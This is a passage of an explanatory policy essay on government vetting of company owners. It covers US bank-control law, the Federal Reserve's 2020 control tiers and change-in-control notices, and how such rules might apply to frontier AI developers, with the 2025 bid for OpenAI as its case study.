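# Vetting the owners of critical companies, and whether it could protect frontier AI developers from capture

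## What does it mean to vet a company's owners, and why ask it of AI developers?

Owner vetting is government review of the people and institutions that own or control a company, backed by a power to refuse or remove those who fail it. Most industries have no such review. Almost anyone with the money can buy a shoe factory, for example, whatever their character or competence. Governments do vet owners in a few industries. Anyone who wants to take over a US bank needs a regulator's approval first, casino owners must satisfy a gaming commission of their honesty for as long as they own the casino, and foreigners may hold no more than a quarter of the votes in a US airline.

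Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case for vetting their owners rests on a fear of capture. A critical company is captured when a person, another company or a state gains the power to use it for their own ends, against the purposes that the law or the company's charter protects.

### Shares, votes and control

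An ordinary share gives its holder part of the company's value (equity) and a vote. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve major decisions. Control is the power to make or direct these decisions, wherever that power comes from.

In a company with dual-class shares, some shares carry several votes each, so an owner's percentage of the votes can differ from their percentage of the equity. If a founder holds 15 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 85 million with one vote each, the founder owns 15 percent of the equity but casts 150 million of the 235 million votes, about 64 percent. Mark Zuckerberg has over 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta 2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform.

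A shareholder can also control a company with well under half of the votes, because most small shareholders do not act together and many never vote. Suppose one investor holds 20 percent of the votes, thousands of people hold the rest, and four in five of their votes are cast at a contested meeting. The investor then needs about a third of those other votes to win, while its opponents need about two thirds. Some minority investors gain further influence from a contractual right to name directors, a veto over new share issues, or a loan that the company cannot easily replace.

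The names on a share register may reveal little about who controls a company. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately benefits from or controls a shareholding, perhaps through a trust and two holding companies. Several people may also act in concert, meaning they coordinate their buying or voting. The law in many industries adds their holdings together, since otherwise three allies with 4 percent each could stay under a 10 percent threshold. Tracing beneficial owners takes work even for governments. In March 2025, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau exempted domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners to it, which released more than 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

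### Approval, fitness and exclusion

Owner-vetting rules differ in when they apply and what they test. Under change-in-control rules, nobody may acquire control of a covered company until a regulator has agreed or a waiting period has passed. Under a continuing fit-and-proper test, the regulator may reassess an owner's integrity, competence and finances at any time, including years after the purchase. Exclusion rules can bar a buyer because of nationality or a security risk, even if the buyer is honest, solvent and capable.

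Real schemes combine these approaches. For example, a bank regulator applies a fitness test when it approves a new controller. The distinction still matters because the approaches fail in different ways. A regulator that only approves purchases has no occasion to act when a long-standing owner becomes reckless. A continuing test covers that owner, but it works only if the regulator is willing to force out someone who already runs the company. A nationality bar is easy to apply but does nothing about a domestic buyer.

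When the government reviews a deal matters as much as the standard it applies. Under prior approval, the buyer must apply and wait, and closing the deal without consent is unlawful. Under a call-in power, the government may review a deal that nobody had to report, sometimes after it has closed, and may then impose conditions or order a sale. A deal subject only to call-in therefore stands unless officials notice it in time. The drawback of prior approval is that harmless buyers must wait too. But undoing the purchase of an AI developer late may achieve little, because making the buyer sell its shares does not retrieve any model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that its engineers have already copied.

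### The reasons, and the parallel with AI

Governments vet owners for different reasons in different industries. Someone who controls a bank can steer deposits into loans to his own businesses, and where the state insures deposits, the public shares any loss. Broadcasters use the airwaves, a limited public resource, under a government licence, so the licence holder's character became a condition of the licence. Casinos handle a lot of cash, and the states that legalised them wanted to keep organised crime out. A nuclear plant's owner might be unable to pay for safe operation, or a foreign government might use its shares to get nuclear material and know-how. A rival state that owned a defence company could learn secrets or interrupt supplies.

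Some politicians now claim that AI belongs on this list. On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act modelled on the licensing of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need the consent of Congress to do business, smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, and every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and likened AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must all accept government conditions before they can start doing business.

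Khan's comparison supports licensing AI companies more than it supports the narrower idea of vetting their owners, since drug makers need approval for their products but nobody examines the character of their shareholders. Jayapal's framework does address ownership: it would ban cross-equity stakes and interlocking boards, and would keep owners of AI infrastructure from owning AI systems. But these rules limit how companies are structured, and the conditions that Broadband Breakfast lists don't include judging whether a particular owner is fit.

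A better reason to look at owners is the harm a model might do. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses the risk that a frontier model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. If models can do that, control of their developers seems to be a public matter, as ownership of nuclear reactors is.

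The rules on what AI developers do depend a good deal on the developers themselves, which weakens the objection that the state should regulate conduct and leave owners alone. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, large developers must publish a safety framework that sets out their own risk thresholds and then comply with it. A new controller could apparently loosen those thresholds, publish the change and stay within the law. The owner's identity would matter less if developers faced strict outside limits on training and release.

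Bank regulators know from long experience the signs of a bad owner, such as prior fraud, borrowed capital or a habit of borrowing from his own bank. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, which also makes the owners of AI developers harder to vet. A regulator could learn little from a clean criminal record and a sound balance sheet about what a buyer means to do with a model.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* draws the parallel with the defence industry instead. It expects US developers to stay in private hands while taking on security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It also argues that the contest has moved from who owns the developers to who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, which is a good reason not to treat ownership as the whole problem.

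### Five routes to capture

Capture could come about in at least five ways.

- A hostile buyer takes over a company against the wishes of its managers, usually by offering a price that its owners find hard to refuse. Elon Musk and a group of investors tried something close to this with OpenAI in 2025.
- A foreign state can buy in through a sovereign fund or a nominally private company, then use the stake to gain secrets or influence. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company under the chairmanship of the UAE's national security adviser, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported, though a stake alone does not amount to control.
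- A supplier of chips, cloud computing or money can dictate terms to a developer that cannot work without it. The Cairo Review points to Amazon Web Services, whose warning to US officials about an Anthropic model reportedly preceded a government restriction on access to it in 2026.
- A founder can tighten his hold from inside, through shares with extra votes or a move to a state with friendlier corporate law. Renta describes how Delaware, long the favoured state for incorporation, made it easier in 2025 for insiders to escape scrutiny of conflicted deals, after Musk and Zuckerberg had threatened to take their companies elsewhere.
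- Insiders who already have access, such as executives, engineers or security staff, can copy a model, tamper with its training or put it to secret use. They need no shares for this, so a review of share purchases would never begin.

### The 2025 bid for OpenAI

The Musk-led offer is the only real case of an unsolicited bid for a frontier AI developer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by early 2025 that nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to end the nonprofit's control to raise capital more easily. Musk had co-founded OpenAI but left in 2018 after failing to gain primary ownership of it (Goldman, 2025, *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*). He founded xAI, a competitor, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

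Musk's lawyer announced the bid on 10 February 2025. xAI and six investment firms joined Musk in the offer. In their letter of intent, the buyers offered $97.375 billion, all in cash, without making the deal conditional on outside loans, and set a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*). They also demanded access to OpenAI's facilities, books, records and staff so that they could examine the business. Such access is routine in a friendly purchase, but here it would have let a direct competitor inspect OpenAI before anyone had agreed to sell.

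It is not obvious what Musk could have bought. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Goldman that neither a person nor a for-profit company can own a nonprofit, although a nonprofit can sell its assets. The money from a sale would have had to serve the charity's mission. Musk would not have gained control of the nonprofit's board unless the sale document provided for it.

Altman refused at once and called the offer a competitor's tactic to slow OpenAI down. On 12 February, Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion to a for-profit (The Washington Times, 2025). The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) reports that the board's counsel argued that the directors' only fiduciary duty was to the mission, and that a competitor had no right to decide what served it.

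That filing makes the bid hard to use as evidence, because it may have been a serious attempt at control or mainly a way to obstruct the conversion and raise its price. Steve Jang, a venture capitalist whom Goldman interviewed, thought Musk probably never expected the board to accept. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, said the offer set a floor, because OpenAI would now have to explain any lower payment to the charity for giving up control.

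The public bodies with a direct say in the bid were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the courts, because OpenAI's parent was a charity. State attorneys general oversee charitable assets, and a sale this large would have needed their involvement. Federal antitrust agencies would also have examined the purchase's effect on competition before it closed. The federal committee that screens foreign investment looks at foreign buyers, and a US citizen led the bidding group. No public body ruled on the bid, because OpenAI's board rejected it.

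California's attorney general came close to judging Musk's motives in April 2025, when the office declined his request to support his legal action against OpenAI. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the office did not see how his action served the public interest. The office's letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), added that Musk appeared to seek "the charitable assets for his own use". This resembles a judgement of a would-be owner, but the office was responding to a request for help in a lawsuit. Charity law requires the attorney general to protect the charity's assets and purpose, and contains no general test of a buyer's fitness to run an AI company.

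OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that left the nonprofit in control and gave Microsoft a 27 percent stake, and neither attorney general blocked it (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Musk's own suit failed in May 2026, when a judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that he had filed too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

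OpenAI's board could block Musk's bid in 2025 by refusing it. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Musk could not bypass the directors by offering to buy shares directly from their holders, as a bidder for a listed company can. Semafor wrote in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (as part of its parent, SpaceX) all expected to go public within the year. Once a company is listed, a bidder can approach its shareholders directly and win control unless a founder, a nonprofit or some other body keeps enough votes to block it. Price is also a barrier. OPB put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, nearly nine times Musk's offer, and at that valuation even a fifth of the company would cost about $170 billion.

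### What US law requires today

No US law in force at the start of December 2026 requires a fitness review of a frontier AI developer's owners. Antitrust and foreign-investment reviews can apply to particular deals, but neither is a general test of an owner's integrity and competence.

Recent federal policy has focused on other measures. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing or preclearance for frontier models, according to the Cairo Review, and set up voluntary government testing before release. The main safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk plans, incident reports and outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*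 (2026). Neither account of the bill mentions approval of owners. The bill had not passed by 1 December, and one of its two lead sponsors was still rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports, and an Illinois law due in 2027 adds independent audits. New York's RAISE Act comes closest of the state laws to addressing ownership. It will bar large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent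 or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The developer must file again every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the facts materially change.

The statements go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, whose bank supervisors already decide who may take control of a New York bank. Under the disclosure section, the office can fine an AI developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected, but it cannot reject the developer's owners.

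The duty is also narrower for publicly traded developers, which must name only those who beneficially own 50 percent or more. This may be because federal securities rules already require holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes. The section does not specify whether the 50 percent refers to equity or votes. If it means equity, the statement would not have to name the founder in the earlier example, who has 15 percent of the shares but 64 percent of the votes.

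## How does a regulator decide who controls a company?

A law that vets owners must first define who counts as an owner. The simplest definition is a single percentage, like the 50 percent in New York's disclosure duty for publicly traded AI developers. But investors can buy slightly less than that and get influence some other way, perhaps through board seats or a supply contract. US banking law has dealt with this problem since 1956. It now combines two fixed tests with an open-ended test of influence, plus detailed rules about when to suspect that influence.

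### The three tests in the Bank Holding Company Act

The Bank Holding Company Act governs companies that control banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, enforces the Act and publishes its text. A company controls a bank, or any other company, if it meets any one of these tests:

- It owns, controls or has the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of the company's voting securities, directly or through others.
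- It controls, in any manner, the election of a majority of the directors.
- The Federal Reserve determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises a controlling influence over the company's management or policies.

The 25 percent test applies to each class of voting shares separately. Suppose a bank has 99 million ordinary shares and 1 million preferred shares (which rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends), and the preferred shareholders alone elect one director. A company that buys 250,000 preferred shares controls the bank under the Act because it has 25 percent of that class, even though it owns only 0.25 percent of all the bank's shares.

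The controlling-influence test came later than the other two. The original Act covered only companies that held 25 percent of the shares, or chose most of the directors, at two or more banks. The Federal Reserve estimated at the time that it would cover 46 companies, according to Falco's *Section 7 of the Clayton Act and "Control" in Bank Holding Company Regulation* (1973). Congress added the controlling-influence test in 1970. According to the preamble to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the rule that now guides these decisions, Congress feared that a company could keep its investment under both fixed thresholds and still direct a bank's management.

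The Federal Reserve has long held that an investor can have a controlling influence even if it cannot determine the outcome of an important decision. In 1997 a federal appeals court required as little as "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". That standard makes evasion harder, but it gave honest investors little idea of whether they would be treated as having control. For decades the Federal Reserve judged each case on its facts, looking at the size of the stake, the presence of other large shareholders, board seats, contracts and business ties.

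### What follows from control

A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve then supervises the whole company. The Federal Reserve can examine the company's operations, demand regular financial reports and set minimum levels of capital and liquidity. The company must also be ready to support its bank financially, and it faces limits on dealings between the bank and its other businesses.

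For many investors, the most onerous consequence of controlling a bank is a restriction on their other business. Congress wanted to keep banking separate from commerce, so a retailer or a cloud company that gained control of a bank would generally have to choose between the bank and its main business. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control*, calls the consequences of becoming a bank holding company "potentially prohibitive". Much of the effect of the definition of control therefore comes from investors who limit their stakes and contracts to avoid meeting it.

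The Act's other purpose was to ensure that companies that control banks have the financial strength and managerial ability to run them safely. This carries over to AI developers fairly easily. Applying the separation from commerce to them is more contentious, although Jayapal's proposed charter law would similarly ban infrastructure owners from owning AI systems.

The Bank Holding Company Act covers only companies. A person who buys 30 percent of a bank in his own name does not become a bank holding company, though he must give notice under a separate law whose regulations presume control at 10 percent. The Home Owners' Loan Act, the counterpart for savings associations, covers individuals as well as companies. A law on AI developers that copied the Bank Holding Company Act's definition would need to add individuals, or a billionaire could avoid the law by buying the shares personally.

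### The 2020 tiers

Under the Act, a company that holds 25 percent or more of a class of another company's voting shares controls it, and the Act presumes that a company with less than 5 percent of every class does not. Between those thresholds, investors had to rely on precedent, informal guidance and their lawyers. The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule divides this range into tiers. In each tier, it presumes that an investor has control if the investor also has some other tie to the company, and the tie can be weaker the more votes the investor has.

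The table shows which ties trigger a presumption of control at each level. The percentages in the top row are the investor's share of any class of voting securities.

| Investor's tie to the company | Under 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | No trigger | 25% or more of the seats, or power to make or block major decisions | Same as at 5% | Same as at 5%, or the chair |
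| Seats on a committee that can bind the company | No trigger | No trigger | More than 25% of the seats | More than 25% of the seats |
| Officers in common | No trigger | Two senior managers, or the chief executive | Same as at 5% | One senior manager |
| Business dealings, as a share of the company's annual revenue or expenses | No trigger | 10% or more | 5% or more, or any dealings off market terms | 2% or more, or any dealings off market terms |
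| Contractual power to restrict major decisions | No trigger | Any | Any | Any |
| Proxy contest for board seats | No trigger | No trigger | Candidates who would bring the investor's share of seats to 25% or more | Same as at 10% |
| Total equity, voting and nonvoting | One third or more | One third or more | One third or more | One third or more |
| Contract to run the company | Any | Any | Any | Any |

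The regulator presumes that an investor does not control the company if it holds less than 10 percent of every class and triggers nothing in the table. An investor with between 10 and 25 percent does not get this presumption, even if it stays within every limit. Separate presumptions apply to advisers to investment funds and to companies that include another company in their consolidated accounts.

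**Directors and officers.** A director counts as the investor's representative if they work for the investor or sit on its board, did either within the past two years, or got the seat through the investor's nomination. An observer who attends meetings without a vote does not count. On a board of eight, one representative is within the limit, but two make up exactly 25 percent, which triggers the presumption. Officers in common are managers who help set the company's major policies while also working for the investor or sitting on its board. The Federal Reserve ignores junior staff the two companies share, reasoning that they add nothing to the investor's influence over policy.

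**Contractual vetoes.** Investors often negotiate rights to block certain decisions. The rule covers any contractual right that lets the investor significantly restrict the company's discretion over operations or policy, for example by blocking a new line of business, the dismissal of a senior manager, a merger or a public listing. Rights to receive ordinary shareholder information, to be consulted periodically or to buy enough new shares to maintain the investor's percentage stake generally don't count.

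Many loan agreements also contain such vetoes. A lender that holds them is presumed to control the borrower only if it also has at least 5 percent of the votes. Commenters on the draft rule objected that this would cover standard loan terms. The Federal Reserve replied that a veto gives its holder the same influence whether or not it is standard, which seems right.

A large customer or supplier can gain power over a company by threatening to stop doing business with it. The Federal Reserve's draft rule on control would have counted business dealings that were large for either party. Commenters objected that a contract may matter a great deal to an investor without giving it any power over the other side, and the Federal Reserve agreed. The final rule measures dealings only against the revenue and expenses of the company whose control is in question. This is the better measure of leverage,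 and it means that a contract with a giant supplier can count even if it is a tiny part of the supplier's own sales.

In a proxy contest, a shareholder asks the others for authority to vote their shares, usually to elect its own candidates over management's. An investor with at least 10 percent of the votes is presumed to control the company if it proposes rival candidates for at least a quarter of the board, even before anyone has voted. The Federal Reserve used to raise concerns when an investor with 10 percent sought proxies on any issue or threatened to sell its shares unless the company changed course, but its 2020 rule includes no presumption of control for either.

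### Money without votes

An investor with no votes may still influence a company that hopes to raise more money from it. The one-third limit on total equity is meant for this case, so it includes nonvoting shares and applies regardless of the investor's share of the votes.

The calculation uses the value of shareholders' equity in the company's accounts, so a loss can raise an investor's percentage. For example, a company might have $4 billion of preferred equity and $6 billion of common equity. An investor with half of the preferred shares, none of which vote, has $2 billion of the $10 billion total, or 20 percent. If the company then loses $5 billion, the common equity falls to $1 billion, and the investor's $2 billion becomes 40 percent of the new $5 billion total. The investor has bought no more shares and may have no more influence over the company than before.

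Commenters warned about this effect on start-ups, which often lose money for years. The Federal Reserve kept the method but required investors to redo the calculation only when they acquire more equity. The investor in the example would not have to redo it until it bought another share. This requirement could be awkward for a fast-growing company that depends on repeated investment from the same backers.

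The Federal Reserve can also count debt as equity if it works like equity, for instance because it ranks below the company's other debts and has an extremely long term. It can leave shares out of the count if they work like debt. It expects to use both powers rarely, mainly to stop investors from relabelling a stake to get under the limit.

### Counting votes and options

To place an investor in a tier, the Federal Reserve calculates the investor's percentage of the shares in a class and of the votes in that class, then uses the higher figure. In the earlier dual-class example, if a holding company owned the founder's shares and all the shares voted together as one class, the Federal Reserve would use the 64 percent of the votes, not the 15 percent of the shares.

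Options and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) also count, as do convertible securities (which can turn into shares), although they carry no votes yet. The Federal Reserve treats the investor as if it had exercised all its rights and nobody else had exercised theirs. If the number of shares depends on a formula, the Federal Reserve uses the maximum.

For example, an investor might own 8 million of a company's 100 million voting shares, or 8 percent, and have a warrant to buy up to 12 million new ones. The Federal Reserve adds those 12 million shares to both the investor's holding and the total, which gives 20 million out of 112 million, or 17.9 percent, and puts the investor in the top tier even before it uses the warrant.

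The Federal Reserve declined to count options only when exercising them would be profitable, as commenters wanted, because a rise in the share price could then push an investor into control of a bank overnight, before it could apply for approval. The exceptions include agreed purchases that haven't closed and rights to buy new shares that only preserve the investor's existing percentage. Nonvoting shares that gain votes only after the investor transfers them don't count either, so long as the transfer is to the issuing company, a widely dispersed group of buyers or someone who already has a majority.

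The Federal Reserve also adds together some holdings of different people. Once a company holds 5 percent of a class of shares, the Federal Reserve counts the shares held by the company's directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families as the company's own. A company with 6 percent whose chief executive owns another 5 percent is therefore treated as holding 11 percent. An investor is also treated as controlling another shareholder's shares if an agreement between them restricts that shareholder's rights, apart from listed exceptions such as a right of first refusal. This rule covers many investors who act together, if the regulator can discover the agreement.

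### A cloud supplier buys into a developer

Suppose Congress applied these tiers to AI developers. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $20 billion a year, of which $1.2 billion, or 6 percent, goes to a cloud supplier on ordinary market terms. The supplier has no directors, shared managers or vetoes at the developer, but it buys the developer's voting shares in three steps.

| Supplier's share of votes | Dealings that trigger the presumption | The same threshold in dollars | Result for $1.2 billion of sales |
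|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% of expenses or more | $2 billion or more | Within the limit |
| 12% | 5% of expenses or more | $1 billion or more | Presumption of control |
| 16% | 2% of expenses or more | $400 million or more | Presumption of control |

With 9 percent of the votes, the supplier is presumed not to control the developer. With 12 percent and the same cloud contract, it is presumed to have control unless it cuts its sales below $1 billion or its votes below 10 percent. At 16 percent, it would have to cut its sales by more than two thirds to get under $400 million, so selling shares would probably be easier.

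The percentage can also change while the relationship stays the same. If the developer's annual expenses grew to $25 billion while it still paid the supplier $1.2 billion, the supplier's share would fall to 4.8 percent. A 12 percent stake would then be within the limit, even if the developer depended on the supplier as much as before.

A real frontier developer's main cloud supplier would probably account for much more than 6 percent of its expenses. If it accounted for 10 percent or more, the supplier would trigger the presumption once it had 5 percent of the votes. With 4.9 percent of the votes, it could provide 60 percent of what the developer buys without triggering the presumption.

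### Contesting a finding, and selling down

A presumption of control does not by itself make an investor a controller. If the Federal Reserve suspects control, it can issue a preliminary determination that states the supporting facts. The investor then has 30 days to propose how to end the controlling relationship, apply for approval to keep it, or contest the finding. An investor who does not respond loses the right to submit more information or have a hearing.

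An investor who contests the finding must submit its evidence in writing. Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the evidence may include a description of all current and proposed relationships between the two companies, copies of their formal agreements, and an argument that these relationships do not amount to control. The Federal Reserve must order a hearing if the investor requests one and important facts are disputed. It then issues a final order. If it finds control, it may direct the investor to end the relationship or to apply for permission to continue it.

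The rule doesn't list facts that defeat a presumption. The cloud supplier might argue that the developer could easily move its work to a competitor, or that another shareholder has 60 percent of the votes and can ignore the supplier. Commenters wanted an automatic exemption for companies with a majority shareholder, but the Federal Reserve declined, partly because the Act allows several companies to control the same company at once. With an exemption, a minority investor could also start to count as controlling the company just because the majority holder had sold its shares. But the Federal Reserve has considered other large shareholders in past cases, so the supplier could presumably still raise the point at a hearing.

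Giving up control of a company is harder than avoiding it in the first place. The Federal Reserve has traditionally assumed that a former controller keeps some influence after selling its shares. Under the 2020 rule, a company that held 25 percent of a class of another's voting securities, or chose most of its directors, at any time in the past two years is still presumed to have control if it keeps 15 percent or more of any class. A parent that sells down from 40 percent to 16 percent would therefore still be presumed to have control for two years, whereas a new investor could buy the same 16 percent without triggering a presumption. The presumption does not apply if someone unconnected to the seller now holds at least half of every class.

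A similar provision would be useful for AI developers, because former controllers may have chosen the senior managers and shaped the company's systems, and they may know its secrets. The two-year period is a rough guess at how long such influence lasts, and nothing suggests it would be right for a company that trains AI models.

### Stakes set just below the line

The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor does not control a bank even if it holds 9.9 percent of the votes, fills one board seat in five and supplies services worth 9.9 percent of the bank's expenses. Because the thresholds are published, investors can easily design stakes that fall just below them. Congress added the controlling-influence test in 1970 because it was worried about such stakes.

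Some commenters on the 2020 rule thought the Federal Reserve was undoing this protection. They said the case-by-case approach had worked well and the new rule would weaken it. One warned that companies could gain more influence over banks without coming under bank regulation, and argued that the Federal Reserve needed discretion because the possible relationships were so varied. Others feared that looser limits would concentrate bank ownership.

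Many investors and banks argued instead that Congress meant to cover only something closer to actual control, and that low thresholds would discourage investment, particularly by banks in young technology companies. One proposed raising the limits on business dealings from 10, 5 and 2 percent of revenue or expenses to 50, 33 and 25 percent. Under those limits, the cloud supplier's 6 percent would never have triggered a presumption of control.

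The Federal Reserve defended the tiers mainly as a way to make its existing practice visible. Investors with less than 25 percent had often struggled to tell in advance whether they would count as controllers, and the Federal Reserve thought clearer rules would help banks attract legitimate investment. It described most of its changes as technical and expected them to change few outcomes. It also stopped routinely asking minority investors for passivity commitments, which are written promises not to influence a bank, and said it would be open to releasing investors from existing ones.

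The regulator kept the power to find that an investor controls a company even when no presumption applies. This is its main answer to the criticism that investors will structure their investments to stay under the thresholds. But it also announced that it generally does not expect to find control unless an investor triggers a presumption. That assurance makes the tiers useful to honest investors, and just as useful to an investor who wants as much influence as possible without supervision.

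Large fund managers may soon have more incentive to stay below the control thresholds. The Federal Reserve has proposed new limits on loans to bank insiders, a group that can include these managers and the companies in which their funds invest. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve And FDIC Propose Long-awaited Regulation O Modernization*, the proposal would generally exempt those companies if the fund manager stays passive, which includes not triggering the presumptions of control. Federal Reserve staff estimated that fund groups were principal shareholders of 66 banks at the end of 2025 and potentially controlled 2,047 other companies. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* that the Federal Reserve has also proposed to amend Regulation Y, which contains the tiered presumptions.

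For AI developers, the most important part of the 2020 rule may be a footnote. There, the Federal Reserve says it may still raise concerns about an especially important business relationship, such as one that is hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions. A developer's supply of chips or computing power could easily fit that description. But the footnote sets no threshold and creates no presumption. If the supplier had less than 5 percent of the votes, the regulator would also have to overcome the Act's presumption that the supplier lacks control.

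## What does a regulator check before someone may buy a bank?

The Bank Holding Company Act doesn't apply to a person who buys a large stake in a US bank in his own name, but a federal regulator can still block the purchase. Since March 1979, the Change in Bank Control Act has required anyone who wants control of an insured bank to notify a federal regulator at least 60 days before buying. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviews purchases of national banks. The Federal Reserve reviews purchases of bank holding companies and of state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) reviews purchases of other insured state banks.

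Each of these agencies has a limited time to object to a purchase. If it doesn't object, the purchase may go ahead without formal approval of the buyer. In *Change in Bank Control*, a January 1979 policy statement, the Federal Reserve said it would block purchases likely to have serious harmful effects and would try to minimise delay and interference in private deals.

### Who must file

A buyer must file a notice with the regulator if the purchase would let him vote 25 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting securities, or direct its management or policies in some other way. Regulators presume that a buyer who would vote between 10 and 25 percent of a class can direct the bank's management or policies if the bank's shares are registered under federal securities law, as those of listed companies are, or if nobody else will hold a larger share of the class. Someone who buys 12 percent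 of a small unlisted bank whose founder keeps 40 percent therefore triggers no presumption. A buyer of 12 percent of a listed bank must either file a notice or show the regulator that he will not control it.

People can also gain control without buying anything. *Change in Bank Control* (2023), an OCC manual for applicants, gives the example of a shareholder who owns 22 percent of a bank when its largest owner sells a 30 percent stake to several unconnected buyers. That shareholder is now the largest, and so has 90 days to file a notice or rebut the presumption of control. Heirs and people who receive shares as a gift also have 90 days. But someone who buys a defaulted loan secured by a controlling block of shares must file before buying it, because they could otherwise foreclose and take the bank.

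People who have controlled a bank continuously since 9 March 1979 can generally buy more shares without filing a notice. A similar exemption in an AI law would let every founder who controlled a developer when the law took effect do the same.

### Relatives and allies

Bank regulators treat people as acting in concert if they knowingly work towards control of the same bank, even without an agreement. They presume that close relatives act in concert. The FDIC's *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), a manual for the agency's staff, defines immediate family to include parents, siblings, children, grandparents, grandchildren, spouses and most in-laws. If a brother owns 6 percent of a listed bank and his sister buys 5 percent, together they own 11 percent and must file jointly or rebut one of the presumptions.

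The regulators make the same presumption about a company and its controlling shareholder, a trust and its trustee, and people who have agreed how to vote or transfer their shares. According to Mondaq's *Acting In Concert*, people with such an agreement can escape the presumption only in narrow circumstances. For example, nearly all the bank's shareholders must have signed the agreement, and it must not touch on management. Anyone who later joins an existing group must file a notice, even if their stake is tiny. The Federal Reserve (2026) listed a case in which three people from Iowa and one from Nebraska gave notice that they wished to join the Leng Family Control Group and keep their shares in the holding company of an Iowa savings bank. They withdrew the notice in June 2026.

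An AI law would need to use this presumption carefully, because investors in private technology companies often sign agreements about how they will vote for directors. A regulator that copied the banking rule could end up treating most of a developer's early backers as one controlling group.

### What the buyer must disclose

Each buyer completes a notice about the deal and a biographical and financial report. The 1978 Act requires buyers to disclose their business activities over the past five years, any significant pending legal proceedings, and any criminal indictment or conviction. They must also disclose their assets and debts, the terms of the purchase and the source of the money. Buyers who are borrowing must name the lender and describe any understanding with that lender. The FDIC also requires a fingerprint card, which it sends to the FBI.

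Staff then check what the buyer has told them. FDIC staff verify where the funds come from and whether they are likely to be available. The OCC expects buyers to explain gaps in their employment history, and can subpoena records and take testimony to find out whether they gave false information. A buyer can correct or challenge damaging information before the OCC decides.

The buyer must also disclose any plan to liquidate the bank, sell its assets, merge it or make another major change to its business or management. This may be the most useful question on the form for an AI developer. A regulator could ask whether the buyer intends to move the model weights, replace the safety staff or loosen the company's published risk thresholds. The buyer could lie, but the regulator could make the written answer a condition of the purchase and then enforce it.

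Congress strengthened this part of the review in 2006. Some buyers had been acquiring banks that had a charter and deposit insurance but almost no business, then using them to start a new business without applying for new insurance. Regulators can now take extra time to study a buyer's plans and object if the bank's prospects look poor.

The public can also comment on the proposed purchase. The buyer must announce it in a local newspaper, usually within 10 days of filing, and the FDIC then allows 20 days for comments. The FDIC can shorten or skip this step in an emergency, or if publicity would seriously threaten the bank.

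### The waiting period and the grounds for refusal

The regulator has 60 days to decide once it considers the notice complete. It can add 30 days at its discretion, then two further periods of up to 45 days each for specific reasons, such as missing information or an uncooperative buyer, for a maximum of 180 days. If the regulator has not objected by the deadline, the buyer may complete the purchase.

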